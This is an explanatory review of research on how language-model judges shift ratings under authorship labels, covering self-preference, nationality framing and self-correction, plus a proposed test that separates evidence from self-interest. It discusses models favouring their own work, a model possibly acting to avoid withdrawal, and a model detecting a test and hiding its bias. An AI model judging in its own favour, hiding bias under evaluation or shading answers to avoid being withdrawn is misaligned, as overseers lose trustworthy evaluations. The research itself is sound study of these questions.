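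One of the 30 styles, the lipogram, avoids a chosen letter, here "e", so anyone can check whether a passage follows the rule. The translation of Queneau's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 cases when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 11 of 38 when it was labelled correctly. People chose it less often with the human label (6 of 33 cases) than with the correct one (12 of 31). Counting letters settles which version follows the rule, so the name should have no effect, and the models' shift here is a mistake.

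The models also explained their choices. Under correct labels, Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version, but under swapped labels it called the same words excessive. In the second study, the same judge compared the same two passages under both sets of labels, which produced 5,846 pairs of explanations. The judge's choice differed in 32.5% of these pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, they favored different passages on that point 30.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% for clarity. The models wrote each explanation after choosing, so these figures describe how they defended their choices and may not show how they made them.

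If the models were predicting the verdicts of readers like the 556 participants, the right effect would have been about 14 points, and theirs was 20 points too large. Published comments on AI writing may be harsher than these participants were, and a good predictor of those comments would then show a larger effect. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a cultural prejudice against machine creativity from their training text, and that post-training strengthened it by treating human preferences as the standard. Their experiments don't separate the effects of training text and post-training.

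Whatever its origin, this bias runs against AI authors. In the second study, correct labels lowered the AI passages' share of choices from 54.5% to 39.9%. An AI judge that favoured AI authors would have chosen their passages more often once it knew which they were.

### Statements from a person, an AI or a person from China

An author's stated nationality can matter as much to how a passage is judged as whether the author is a human or a machine. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, including lockdowns and the sovereignty of Taiwan. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from France,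 China or the USA, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it for all four models, and most of all for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Its agreement fell by 6.18% across all topics and by 24.43% on politics and international relations. But on the war in Gaza, Deepseek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese sources than with unattributed ones, and slightly less with those attributed to American sources.

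In one case, Deepseek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that someone from China should be expected to support the One-China Principle, and so should not be saying this. That is a reasonable prediction about the author, and a good reason to doubt that the author is from China, but not a reason to reject the statement. Deepseek seems to have confused a judgement with a probability, marking the statement down because someone from China was unlikely to make it.

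Every model except o3-mini agreed less, on average, with statements it was told it had written, whether or not it had actually written them. o3-mini agreed slightly more. Some topics were exceptions, such as the origin of COVID-19, where Mistral gave 98.3% agreement to statements it had supposedly written and about 95% to those attributed to the other models. On Taiwan, Deepseek gave 50% to two of Grok 2's statements when no source was named, but 0% when told it had written them itself. It explained that they contradicted the One-China policy. Deepseek may have been rejecting the statements as out of character rather than finding them less convincing.

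### Sticking to an earlier answer

The results differ when a model judges an answer it has just given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a city and recorded the probability of each option. A second prompt either included the model's earlier answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The first model then gave its final answer.

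Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With the earlier answer visible and no advice, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence was on average 0.21 higher than an ideal reasoner's. With the earlier answer hidden and no advice, its confidence almost exactly matched the ideal reasoner's.

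The researchers then repeated the experiment but told Gemma that the earlier answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 31.3% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference.

This is close to the reverse of what the evidence justifies. An ideal reasoner would stick more firmly to a visible answer from another model than to its own. Gemma's own answer came from information it still has, so seeing that answer should give it almost no new information. Another model's answer could add a lot. Suppose Gemma gives an option a probability of 0.6, and a second model that is right 75% of the time has chosen the same option. If their errors are independent, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and the probability rises to 0.82. Similar models make many of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

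Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that Gemma copied the visible answer without reconsidering the question. They asked it which of two numbers is even, which it always gets right. When they replaced its earlier answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. The second explanation was that anything written in the prompt outweighs knowledge the model has to recall, but the effect was just as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

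They conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself, as people do. But a predictor could produce the same pattern just by imitating people who stand by their answers. Stubbornness also doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, because a model defending its answers would do better to discount opposing advice, and Gemma gave it too much weight. With its answer hidden, Gemma adjusted its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires when advice opposed its choice, and 1.10 times as much when advice supported it.

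### Moving an error out of the model's own turn

The claim that 5 × 16 = 96 needs correcting, whoever wrote it. Chen, Su and colleagues tested whether models correct such false claims less often when the claims appear to be their own (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026).

Researchers inserted a wrong claim into the model's written reasoning and kept only the tasks where the model continued without correcting it. In one condition, they then asked the model to audit its work. In the others, before asking for the audit, they repeated the claim byte for byte in a user's message, a tool's output, or a block of stored "memory" supplied by the system. Another language model recorded whether the reply explicitly said that the claim was wrong.

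Repeating the claim outside the model's own reasoning significantly increased explicit corrections, by 23 to 93 percentage points, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 60% of them in a user's message and 87% in a memory block. Each combination had only 30 tasks, so these figures are rough.

Repetition could explain part of the gain, since a repeated claim attracts attention, but repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly corrected 16.7% of the claims without repetition, 40.0% when a meaningless pair of tags surrounded the repeated claim, and 70.0% when the claim was in a memory block. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain, and the memory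 label accounts for the rest.

These results are better evidence of what models report than of what they can work out. The models often recalculated and reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, and moving the claim did not significantly affect the final answers. However, in a separate test on tasks that Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside.

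The researchers had inserted the claims into the models' "own" reasoning as a kind of prefill, so the effect must come from where the claim appears, not from the model recognising its own work. Chen and colleagues attribute it to post-training, which gives models a lot of practice in responding to users and tools but very little in objecting to a particular line of their own reasoning. Models that already flagged most errors had less room to improve. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, flagged every error under every label.

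Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that a model inflates its ratings of work far more when the work appears in the model's own turn than when the model is told it wrote the work.

### Preferring one's own work without a label

A model might also prefer its own work without being told who wrote it. The best-known evidence is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, where Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell roughly in line with their ability to recognise them.

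The researchers took this as evidence, though not proof, that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They also labelled the summaries with the models' names. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it, even when the names were swapped. Swapping the names made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

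A model can prefer its own unlabelled text without recognising it. Post-trained models predict their own text more easily, so a preference for familiar wording would look like favouritism, as would a preference for a certain style. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models choose the better of two short programs, one of them their own. They had other models judge the same pairs to separate a model's favouritism from the quality of its code.

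Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's program in 63.4% of the same pairs. Claude's preference for its own code therefore exceeded what Gemini's judgment of quality would explain by 11.8 points. But Claude also tended to choose programs with a written description. When only one of the two had a description, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when neither program was its own. After the researchers removed the descriptions, comments and type annotations and renamed local variables, Claude's excess preference for its own code fell to −1.1 points. Models in this experiment identified whether a single program was theirs with 49% to 58% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so recognition is unlikely to explain the original preference.

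Quality is the other obvious confounder. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, from which each model repeatedly chose 20. Since every selection came from the same list, none carried a model's style. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them.

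Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher marks on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two models that gave almost everything the same marks.

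### The words "your own selection"

For each judge, the same researchers then took pairs of selections that it had rated almost equally, one by the judge itself and one by another model. They labeled each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

The judges' own selections and the other models' selections both averaged 4.9 under the "own" label and 4.5 under the other label. The true author made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher marks under the "own" label. On average, that label raised marks above the unlabelled level, and the other label lowered them below it.

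This is the clearest case so far of models favouring what they believe to be their own work, and it is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Grok 4.3 had rated its own unlabelled selections 0.67 points below other models' selections, and the smaller of two Qwen models had rated its own 0.90 points below. By those ratings, the label "your own selection" was evidence of lower quality, yet both models gave higher marks under it.

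Part of the gap may come from an ordinary penalty for AI work rather than from favouring oneself. The label "another language model" attributes the selection to a machine, and Haverals and Martin's results suggest that such a label lowers marks. The label "your own selection" doesn't mention a machine. If the penalty explains the lower mark, only the rise above the unlabelled level needs a different explanation.

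Actual names give much less consistent results. Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon mark four documents he had written himself, changing only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude.md". Compared with rival models' names, a model's own family name changed its marks by −0.10 points for Claude, −0.04 for GPT and +0.05 for Gemini on a ten-point scale.

The averages are small, but the effect varied widely between documents. Claude's own name lowered its mark for one document by 0.56 points and raised its mark for another by 0.75. That increase also depended on how the document reached the model. In an exploratory comparison with no label, Claude's name added 0.69 points when Popov sent the text through an outside service, made no difference when he sent it through Claude's own software, and subtracted 0.28 when he uploaded the file. With 90 documents that AI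 systems had written, he did find some preference for a model's own family, along with biases that again varied between documents. A filename is also a vague label, since "From Claude" might mean that Claude wrote the document, edited it or merely passed it on.

### Stereotypes, chat training, commitment and self-interest

Learned stereotypes are the most natural explanation for the effects of "AI-authored" and "a person from China". People have written a lot about how machines lack creativity and about what Chinese citizens believe, and a model can learn both stereotypes without favoring any particular result. Stereotypes can also explain why the direction of the effects changes with the topic. They don't explain why Gemma is so much more likely to stick with a visible answer when the answer is its own, because people don't have stereotypes about how well Gemma knows latitudes.

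Habits from chat training explain more of the results. Post-training rewards answers that people like, which could teach a model both to defer to human authors and to give in too easily when someone disagrees. It also gives models far more practice at correcting other people's claims than their own. If this explanation is right, a base model should show weaker effects than the chat model built from it, at least if the base model can do the task. The explanation fits the "your own selection" result less well, because assistants are usually trained to be modest, yet the label raised their marks.

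Commitment to earlier answers fits Kumaran and colleagues' results best, because the effect disappeared when the answer belonged to another model. It could also contribute whenever a model rates work in its own turn. It can't fully explain the results for the story ingredients, because half of the selections that the judges took to be their own came from other models.

If models judged out of self-interest, they would give higher marks to work presented as their own, whether or not they wrote it. The "own selection" result fits this, as does GPT-4's preference for summaries with its name on them. But most of the models in Germani and Spitale's experiment agreed less with statements they supposedly wrote, two of Popov's three models gave slightly lower marks to work under their own family's name, and the models that judged Queneau's exercises preferred human authors to AI ones. A model might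 also gain from appearing modest or flattering people, but if self-interest can explain both high and low marks, it no longer predicts which a model will give its own work.

The judge had nothing to gain from giving a high mark in any of these experiments, so even the favourable results show a bias without showing that it serves an aim. Human writing is full of people who think well of their own work, and a model that has just read the words "your own selection" may be giving the mark such a person would give.

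## A matched-prompt test that separates evidence from self-interest

When a model rates its own work highly, some of the high rating may be justified. To find out how much, an experimenter could have the model score the same passage under several authorship labels, work out how far each label should move the score, and subtract that from how far it did. This test is still a proposal; a literature search found no study that has run all of it, though several have run parts.

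Chae and colleagues came closest to the right arrangement of labels. Each of their ten judges rated 40 matched pairs of selections under both labels, three times each, for a total of 4,800 ratings. But the ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, with no estimate of how much a label should have changed them. Kumaran and colleagues had such an estimate, based on Bayes' rule, but they never used a human label or the model's own name.

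### The passages and the labels

The experimenter collects short passages from people, from the tested model and from another model, all written in response to the same requests. The tested model then scores every passage under six labels:

- no label
- "Written by a human"
- "Written by another AI"
- "Written by" and the tested model's name
- "Written by you"
- an irrelevant line, such as "Filed on a Tuesday"

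Many of these labels will have to be false because the words must stay fixed. With 200 passages from each source and five wordings of each line, the test needs 15,600 scores, which take little compute on an open model.

The irrelevant line shows how much any extra line changes the scores. Amin and colleagues used a similar control for the codes they added to articles. On one model, wrong codes of the same form raised the score about half as much as the right ones. The different wordings show how much the phrasing changes the scores. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for poems, using rewordings of the same request.

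The label and the passage should always be in the same turn of the chat, preferably the user's, because the turn itself can affect a model's judgment. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions and put each of the four possible answers in either the Assistant's turn or the user's message. On average, the models rated the same answer 15.8 percentage points more likely to be true when it was in the Assistant's turn. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, they also changed "your answer" to "the answer" when they moved the answer to the user's message, so the turn and the wording changed together. In Khullar and colleagues' ratings, stated authorship usually made a difference of less than half a point out of ten.

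Each comparison between labels has a different purpose:

| Comparison | What it measures | Warranted shift |
|---|---|---|
| No label and the irrelevant line | The effect of adding any line | About zero |
| Two wordings of one label | The effect of rewording | About zero |
| "A human" and "another AI" | Use of authorship as evidence | Estimated from genuine text |
| "Another AI" and "you" | Evidence plus any favouritism | Estimated from genuine text |
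| The model's name and "you" | The effect of being addressed as the author | About zero |

### Measured, warranted and residual shifts

Let $a$ and $b$ be labels that name the authors $A$ and $B$, and let $x$ be the passage or ending that the model scores. The measured shift is the difference between the tested model's two log-probabilities:

$$M = \ln P(x \mid a, c) - \ln P(x \mid b, c)$$

The warranted shift is the log-likelihood ratio in text that the two authors really wrote:

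$$W = \ln P^*(x \mid A, c) - \ln P^*(x \mid B, c)$$

Here $P^*$ stands for the true frequencies. The residual is $R = M - W$. An ideal predictor that trusted the labels would have a residual of zero. (Sometimes the measured shift alone is suspicious, because it exceeds the cap on what a label can add.)

Scores for whole passages show whether the model uses a label as evidence of style and subject, but few words in a passage serve anyone's interests. A test for self-interest therefore needs endings that favour or disfavour the author.

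Suppose each passage gives the answer to an engineering problem about a bridge and continues, "An independent examiner checked the answer and found it". The endings are "correct" and "wrong". The problems are too hard for the tested model to check an answer while reading, since otherwise its own check would screen off the label. The tested model's answers are right 70% of the time and the other model's are right 60% of the time. Of the probability that the tested model gives to the two endings, "correct" gets 85% under "Written by you" and 62% under "Written by another AI". (All of these numbers are invented, and "another AI" is taken to mean the other model.)

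| Label | Answers that are right | Log-odds | Predicted to be right | Log-odds | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 70% | 0.85 | 85% | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| "Another AI" | 60% | 0.41 | 62% | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Difference | | 0.44 | | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The measured shift is 1.25, the warranted shift is 0.44 and the residual is 0.80, all calculated from unrounded figures. The label "you" multiplies the predicted odds of a correct answer by about 3.5, but the evidence justifies multiplying them by only about 1.6. Nearly all of the residual comes from overrating the answers labelled "you", because the prediction for the other model is almost right.

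Log-odds are the log-probability of "correct" minus that of "wrong". They are useful here because a label may also make some third continuation more likely, which lowers the probability of both endings. If both fall in the same proportion, the log-odds don't change.

Scoring one-word endings takes some care. *Represented but misread* (2026) asks models whether a human or an AI wrote a text and reads the answer from the probabilities of the two words. It adds up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, averages over both orders of the options, and excludes from its comparisons any condition where the two answers together have less than 30% of the probability. Without that last check, an experimenter might calculate precise log-odds for two words that the model was very unlikely to produce.

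The definition of $W$ assumes that the predictor trusts the labels completely. If each label has a 90% chance of being right, and the other model is the only alternative, the warranted predictions become 69% and 61%. The warranted shift falls to 0.35 and the residual rises to 0.89. An ideal predictor that doubted the labels would shift its predictions by less than $W$, so distrust can't explain a measured shift larger than $W$.

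### Estimating the warranted shift

For two fixed endings, the experimenter can count how often each model is right. With 100 answers from each model, the 95% margin of error on the warranted shift is about ±0.59, which is larger than the shift itself. With 1,000 answers each, it is ±0.19. The margin is somewhat smaller if both models answer the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones.

Whole passages almost never recur, so counting doesn't work for them. A separate reference model can score the passage twice, each time after a genuine sample of one author's writing. Hu and colleagues used this method to identify authors. The difference between the two scores is the estimate of $W$. The tested model shouldn't produce these scores, because any bias it has about its own writing could enter the estimate and cancel out in the subtraction.

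The estimated shift will be too small if the samples don't make their authors clear. Hu and colleagues assume that a sample identifies its author with certainty, but a short one may not. In the earlier example, the word "furthermore" had a probability of 0.04 from an AI and 0.01 from a human. If each sample leaves a 10% chance that the other author wrote it, the reference model's predictions become 0.037 and 0.013, and the estimated shift is 1.05 nats instead of 1.39. A tested model that shifted by exactly the right amount would then appear to have a residual of 0.34 nats.

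The reference model also makes ordinary prediction errors. An error cancels if the model overestimates a word's probability by the same factor for both authors, but if the model predicts human prose more accurately than the prose of a recent AI system, all of the resulting error goes into the residual.

For text by the tested model, half of the estimate can be exact. The software samples directly from the model's probabilities, so scoring the passage under the original request gives its true probability. This works only if the test prompt includes the same request and the sampling settings haven't altered the probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses models' log-probabilities in a similar way to test which model wrote a text. Nobody can compute the true probability of a human's passage, so the human half of the estimate still needs the reference model.

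Running the same procedure with two human authors, such as Brunel and another Victorian engineer, can show how large these errors are, because the tested model has no stake in which of them wrote a passage. If the residual for these authors is typically 0.5 nats, a residual of 0.5 nats under "you" is little evidence of self-interest.

### "You" against the model's own name

Suppose the tested model is called Avon. "Written by Avon" and "Written by you" then name the same author, so if the model knows it is Avon, the warranted shift between the two prompts is zero. The experimenter doesn't need a reference model or a count of right answers to establish this. This is the strongest contrast in the test because an error in estimating the evidence can't produce a difference between the prompts.

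The model has to identify as Avon, so the experimenter can put "You are Avon" at the start of every prompt, including those without a label. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method, giving models either their true identity or a false one in the system instructions (the developer's text at the start of a chat). It measures both self-identification and self-preference. This test should also measure both, because a model that doesn't identify as Avon may have good reason to respond differently to the two labels.

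A real name also carries a reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised marks regardless of who wrote the text, and "Gemini" lowered the marks from every judge. Claude favoured its own correctly labelled text by 13 points. This need not be self-interest, since Gemini also raised its marks for text labelled "Claude", by up to 21 points. Chae and colleagues left names out of their labels for this reason. A real name may also cover several versions of a model with different abilities, whereas "you" refers only to the current one.

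An invented name has no such history. The experimenter can tell the same model that it is Avon in some prompts and Tamar in others, and use the labels "Avon", "Tamar" and "you" with both identities. If the model prefers the sound of "Avon", it will favour that name under either identity, but if it favours whichever name it has been given, its preference will switch when its identity does.

Even with invented names, the two labels can suggest different kinds of document. "Written by you" sounds like the start of a revision request, while "Written by Avon" could introduce an article about AI. Using several wordings, such as "Your earlier answer" and "Avon's earlier answer", makes the labels more alike.

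A result of zero would not rule out self-interest. If the model identifies itself as Avon and is biased towards its own work, the bias may be equally strong for work labelled as Avon's and work labelled as "yours", and would then cancel out. This contrast can detect a special response to "you", but detecting favouritism that applies to both labels still requires the comparison with other authors.

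### Crossing two models and two sets of texts

In the crossed comparison, the tested model and the other model both score answers under both of their names. Call the models A and B, and suppose that A's measured shift towards A's answers is 1.25, as in the example. B's shift for the same pair of labels helps to explain the residual:

| B's shift towards answers labelled "A" | Simplest explanation |
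|---|---|
| 1.25 | Both models overrate A equally, perhaps because of its reputation |
| 0.44 | B follows the evidence and only A overrates A |
| −0.36 | Each model overrates itself by 0.80 |

Subtracting B's shift from A's removes the warranted part and the effect of any reputation that both models accept, but not the effect of differences in what the models know. For example, if A was trained partly on reports of its own test results and B wasn't, their shifts could differ without any favouritism.

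Both models should score both sets of texts to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the true author. If a model responds only to the label, its scores will shift by about the same amount on A's passages as on B's. If it recognises its own writing, the shift will depend on who really wrote the passage. Chae and colleagues found no such dependence in their marks.

A close relative of the tested model, like those that Song and colleagues compared, would make a useful third reader because it has probably absorbed the same stereotypes. If the tested model favours answers under its own name much more than the relative favours those same answers, a shared stereotype is unlikely to explain the difference.

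### The base-model control

The experimenter should also run the test on the tested model's base model. It has had no chat training, so a residual there must have another source, such as human writing about AI or a flaw in the prompts. But its training data may not include the tested model's name, or it may not have learned to connect "you" with itself. If the base model shows no shift, that is therefore weak evidence about what the two models would do if both interpreted the label correctly.

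Post-training and the chat format can each change the results, so the comparison needs three versions: the base model in plain text, the post-trained model in plain text, and the post-trained model in a chat. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration in all three. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points in the base model, 12 in the post-trained model in plain text, and 17 in the chat. Averaged across their six models, post-training accounted for most of the increase and the chat format for a small part.

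A residual that appears only after post-training could therefore come from a general rise in confidence, which is another reason to look at both the predictions under each label and the difference between them.

### What a residual can show

A residual means that a label moved the prediction by more or less than the evidence justified. The experimenter has to rule out miscalibration, stereotypes and effects of the chat format before attributing the residual to self-interest.

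The residual is unaffected if a model adds the same amount to the log-odds under every label, but not if it multiplies them all by the same factor. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma 3 12B's raw log-odds by 3.3 before its confidence matched its accuracy. In that model's raw log-odds, a warranted shift of 0.44 would appear as 1.46, leaving a residual of 1.02 without any favouritism. The experimenter should therefore estimate the correction from unlabelled problems and apply it to every label.

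In the worked example, no single multiplier on the log-odds explains both predictions. Moving from 70% to 85% requires doubling the log-odds. Doubling them would also turn 60% into about 70%, but the model predicted 62%. So the model must be treating the two labels differently, though not necessarily because it has a motive. Its training data may have included many boasts about its own abilities, or it may have learned from chat training that the Assistant is usually right.

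A motive should produce a more specific pattern, with the direction of the bias depending on the stakes. In half of the prompts, the experimenter can add that the developers will withdraw the author if the answer is wrong. In the other half, the experimenter can add that the problem is a test for dangerous abilities and that the developers will withdraw the author if the answer is correct. The experimenter must also specify that the author learned this only after answering. Otherwise the author might have failed deliberately to avoid withdrawal, and the stakes would be evidence about whether the answer is correct.

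Suppose the residual is 1.0 when a correct answer helps the author and 0.6 when it hurts. The average, 0.8, measures the model's tendency to overrate its own answers regardless of the consequences. Half the difference between the two residuals, 0.2, measures the effect of the stakes. A system that cared about surviving but not about looking competent should have a negative residual when a correct answer would lead to its withdrawal.

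The test should also include the same stakes with "another AI" as the author. If the part that depends on the stakes is still 0.2, the model may only be predicting that threatened machines in stories tend to be spared. If that part appears only when the author is "you", self-interest becomes much more plausible, though the model might still be predicting a self-interested character without having an aim of its own. That explanation is less likely if the ending is an independent examiner's verdict, because the Assistant isn't the one speaking.

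### When the model recognises the test or its own text

A model that detects the test could hide a bias by predicting accurately during it. The model would have to detect the test, connect it with some consequence and adjust its probabilities, which is more than ordinary favouritism requires. To check for this, an experimenter could put some of the labels and passages inside ordinary-looking documents and see whether the residual grows. If it doesn't, the model may be unbiased, or it may have detected those prompts too.

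A model can also reduce the measured effect without hiding anything, by recognising who wrote a passage despite the label. Suppose this happens with 40% of the passages, and the label has no effect on those. The average measured shift falls from 1.25 to 0.75. Subtracting the full warranted shift of 0.44 then leaves a residual of only 0.31, although the residual on the other passages is still 0.80.

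Shorter passages reduce this problem. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* gives limits on the error rate that shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, so a long passage can make its author obvious even when its label is false. Having models choose from a fixed set of sentences, as Chae and colleagues did, doesn't fully hide their identities either. A simple classifier still identified which of the ten models had made a selection in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

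After each scoring run, the experimenter can use the method in *Represented but misread* to ask the model, in a separate prompt, who wrote the passage. The experimenter can then separately analyse the passages whose labels the model seems to have accepted. The answers are only a rough guide, because post-trained models can detect authorship in one way and report it in another. Scores must also be compared only within each passage, since these models already have lower entropy on their own text.

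### How many passages and wordings

The number of passages depends on how much the residual varies from one to the next. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the number needed for a 90% chance of detecting an average residual of $\Delta$, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

$$n = \frac{10.5\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 2 nats (an invented figure), detecting a residual of 0.80 takes 66 passages, and detecting one of 0.20 takes 1,051. Uncertainty in the warranted shift adds further error, which more passages won't reduce unless the experimenter also collects more genuine text.

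Repeating the same prompt doesn't remove the need to test more passages. Popov made 152 calls for every combination of model, document and filename, which measured the average marks very precisely but for only four documents. For Claude, the part of the filename's effect that varied between documents had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, twice that of the part that was constant across them. Gemini marked one document 0.24 points higher with the name "Chen" than with "Sergey", and another 0.35 points lower. An experimenter who tested only one of these two documents could have reported a bias for or against "Chen", depending on which one they chose. In his second study, Popov used many more texts and only 12 calls for each combination.

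For the same reason, a thousand tokens from one passage don't count as a thousand independent observations. Marklová and colleagues had about 93,000 pairs of token probabilities, but calculated their margins of error by resampling whole poems.

Results can also vary with the wording. If four versions of "Written by you" give residuals near zero and a fifth gives 4.0, the average of 0.80 comes almost entirely from the fifth. The experimenter should choose the wordings, endings and expected directions before seeing any results, and report the results for each wording separately.

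### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

The full test needs log-probabilities for text that the experimenter supplies, and Song and colleagues note that most commercial models don't provide these. Access varies even among one company's models. Kumaran and colleagues obtained probabilities from GPT-4o but not from o1-preview, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues obtained them from GPT-5.2, which rated answers 7.6 points more likely to be true when they appeared in its own turn. Commercial systems that provide probabilities usually do so only for words the model generates, so an experimenter can score one-word endings but not whole passages.

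If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the experimenter can have it complete the sentence many times and count the endings. In the worked example, 100 completions under each label would give a margin of error of about ±0.68 on the measured shift for one passage, and averaging over many passages would reduce it. This can be cheap, since Popov's 10,944 calls cost about $36. Counting is impractical for whole passages, because a passage with a log-probability of −40 would appear about once in $2 \times 10^{17}$ attempts.

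Asking the model to state a percentage is easier than measuring the probability it assigns, but the two measures can differ widely. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved answers from the user's turn to the Assistant's, the probability Llama 3.1 70B assigned to their being true rose by 11.0 points, while the percentage it stated rose by only 1.5. In Qwen3 30B, the assigned probability rose by 7.0 points and the stated percentage by 35.4. A test that relied on stated percentages would have shown almost no effect in the Llama model and a very large one in the Qwen model.
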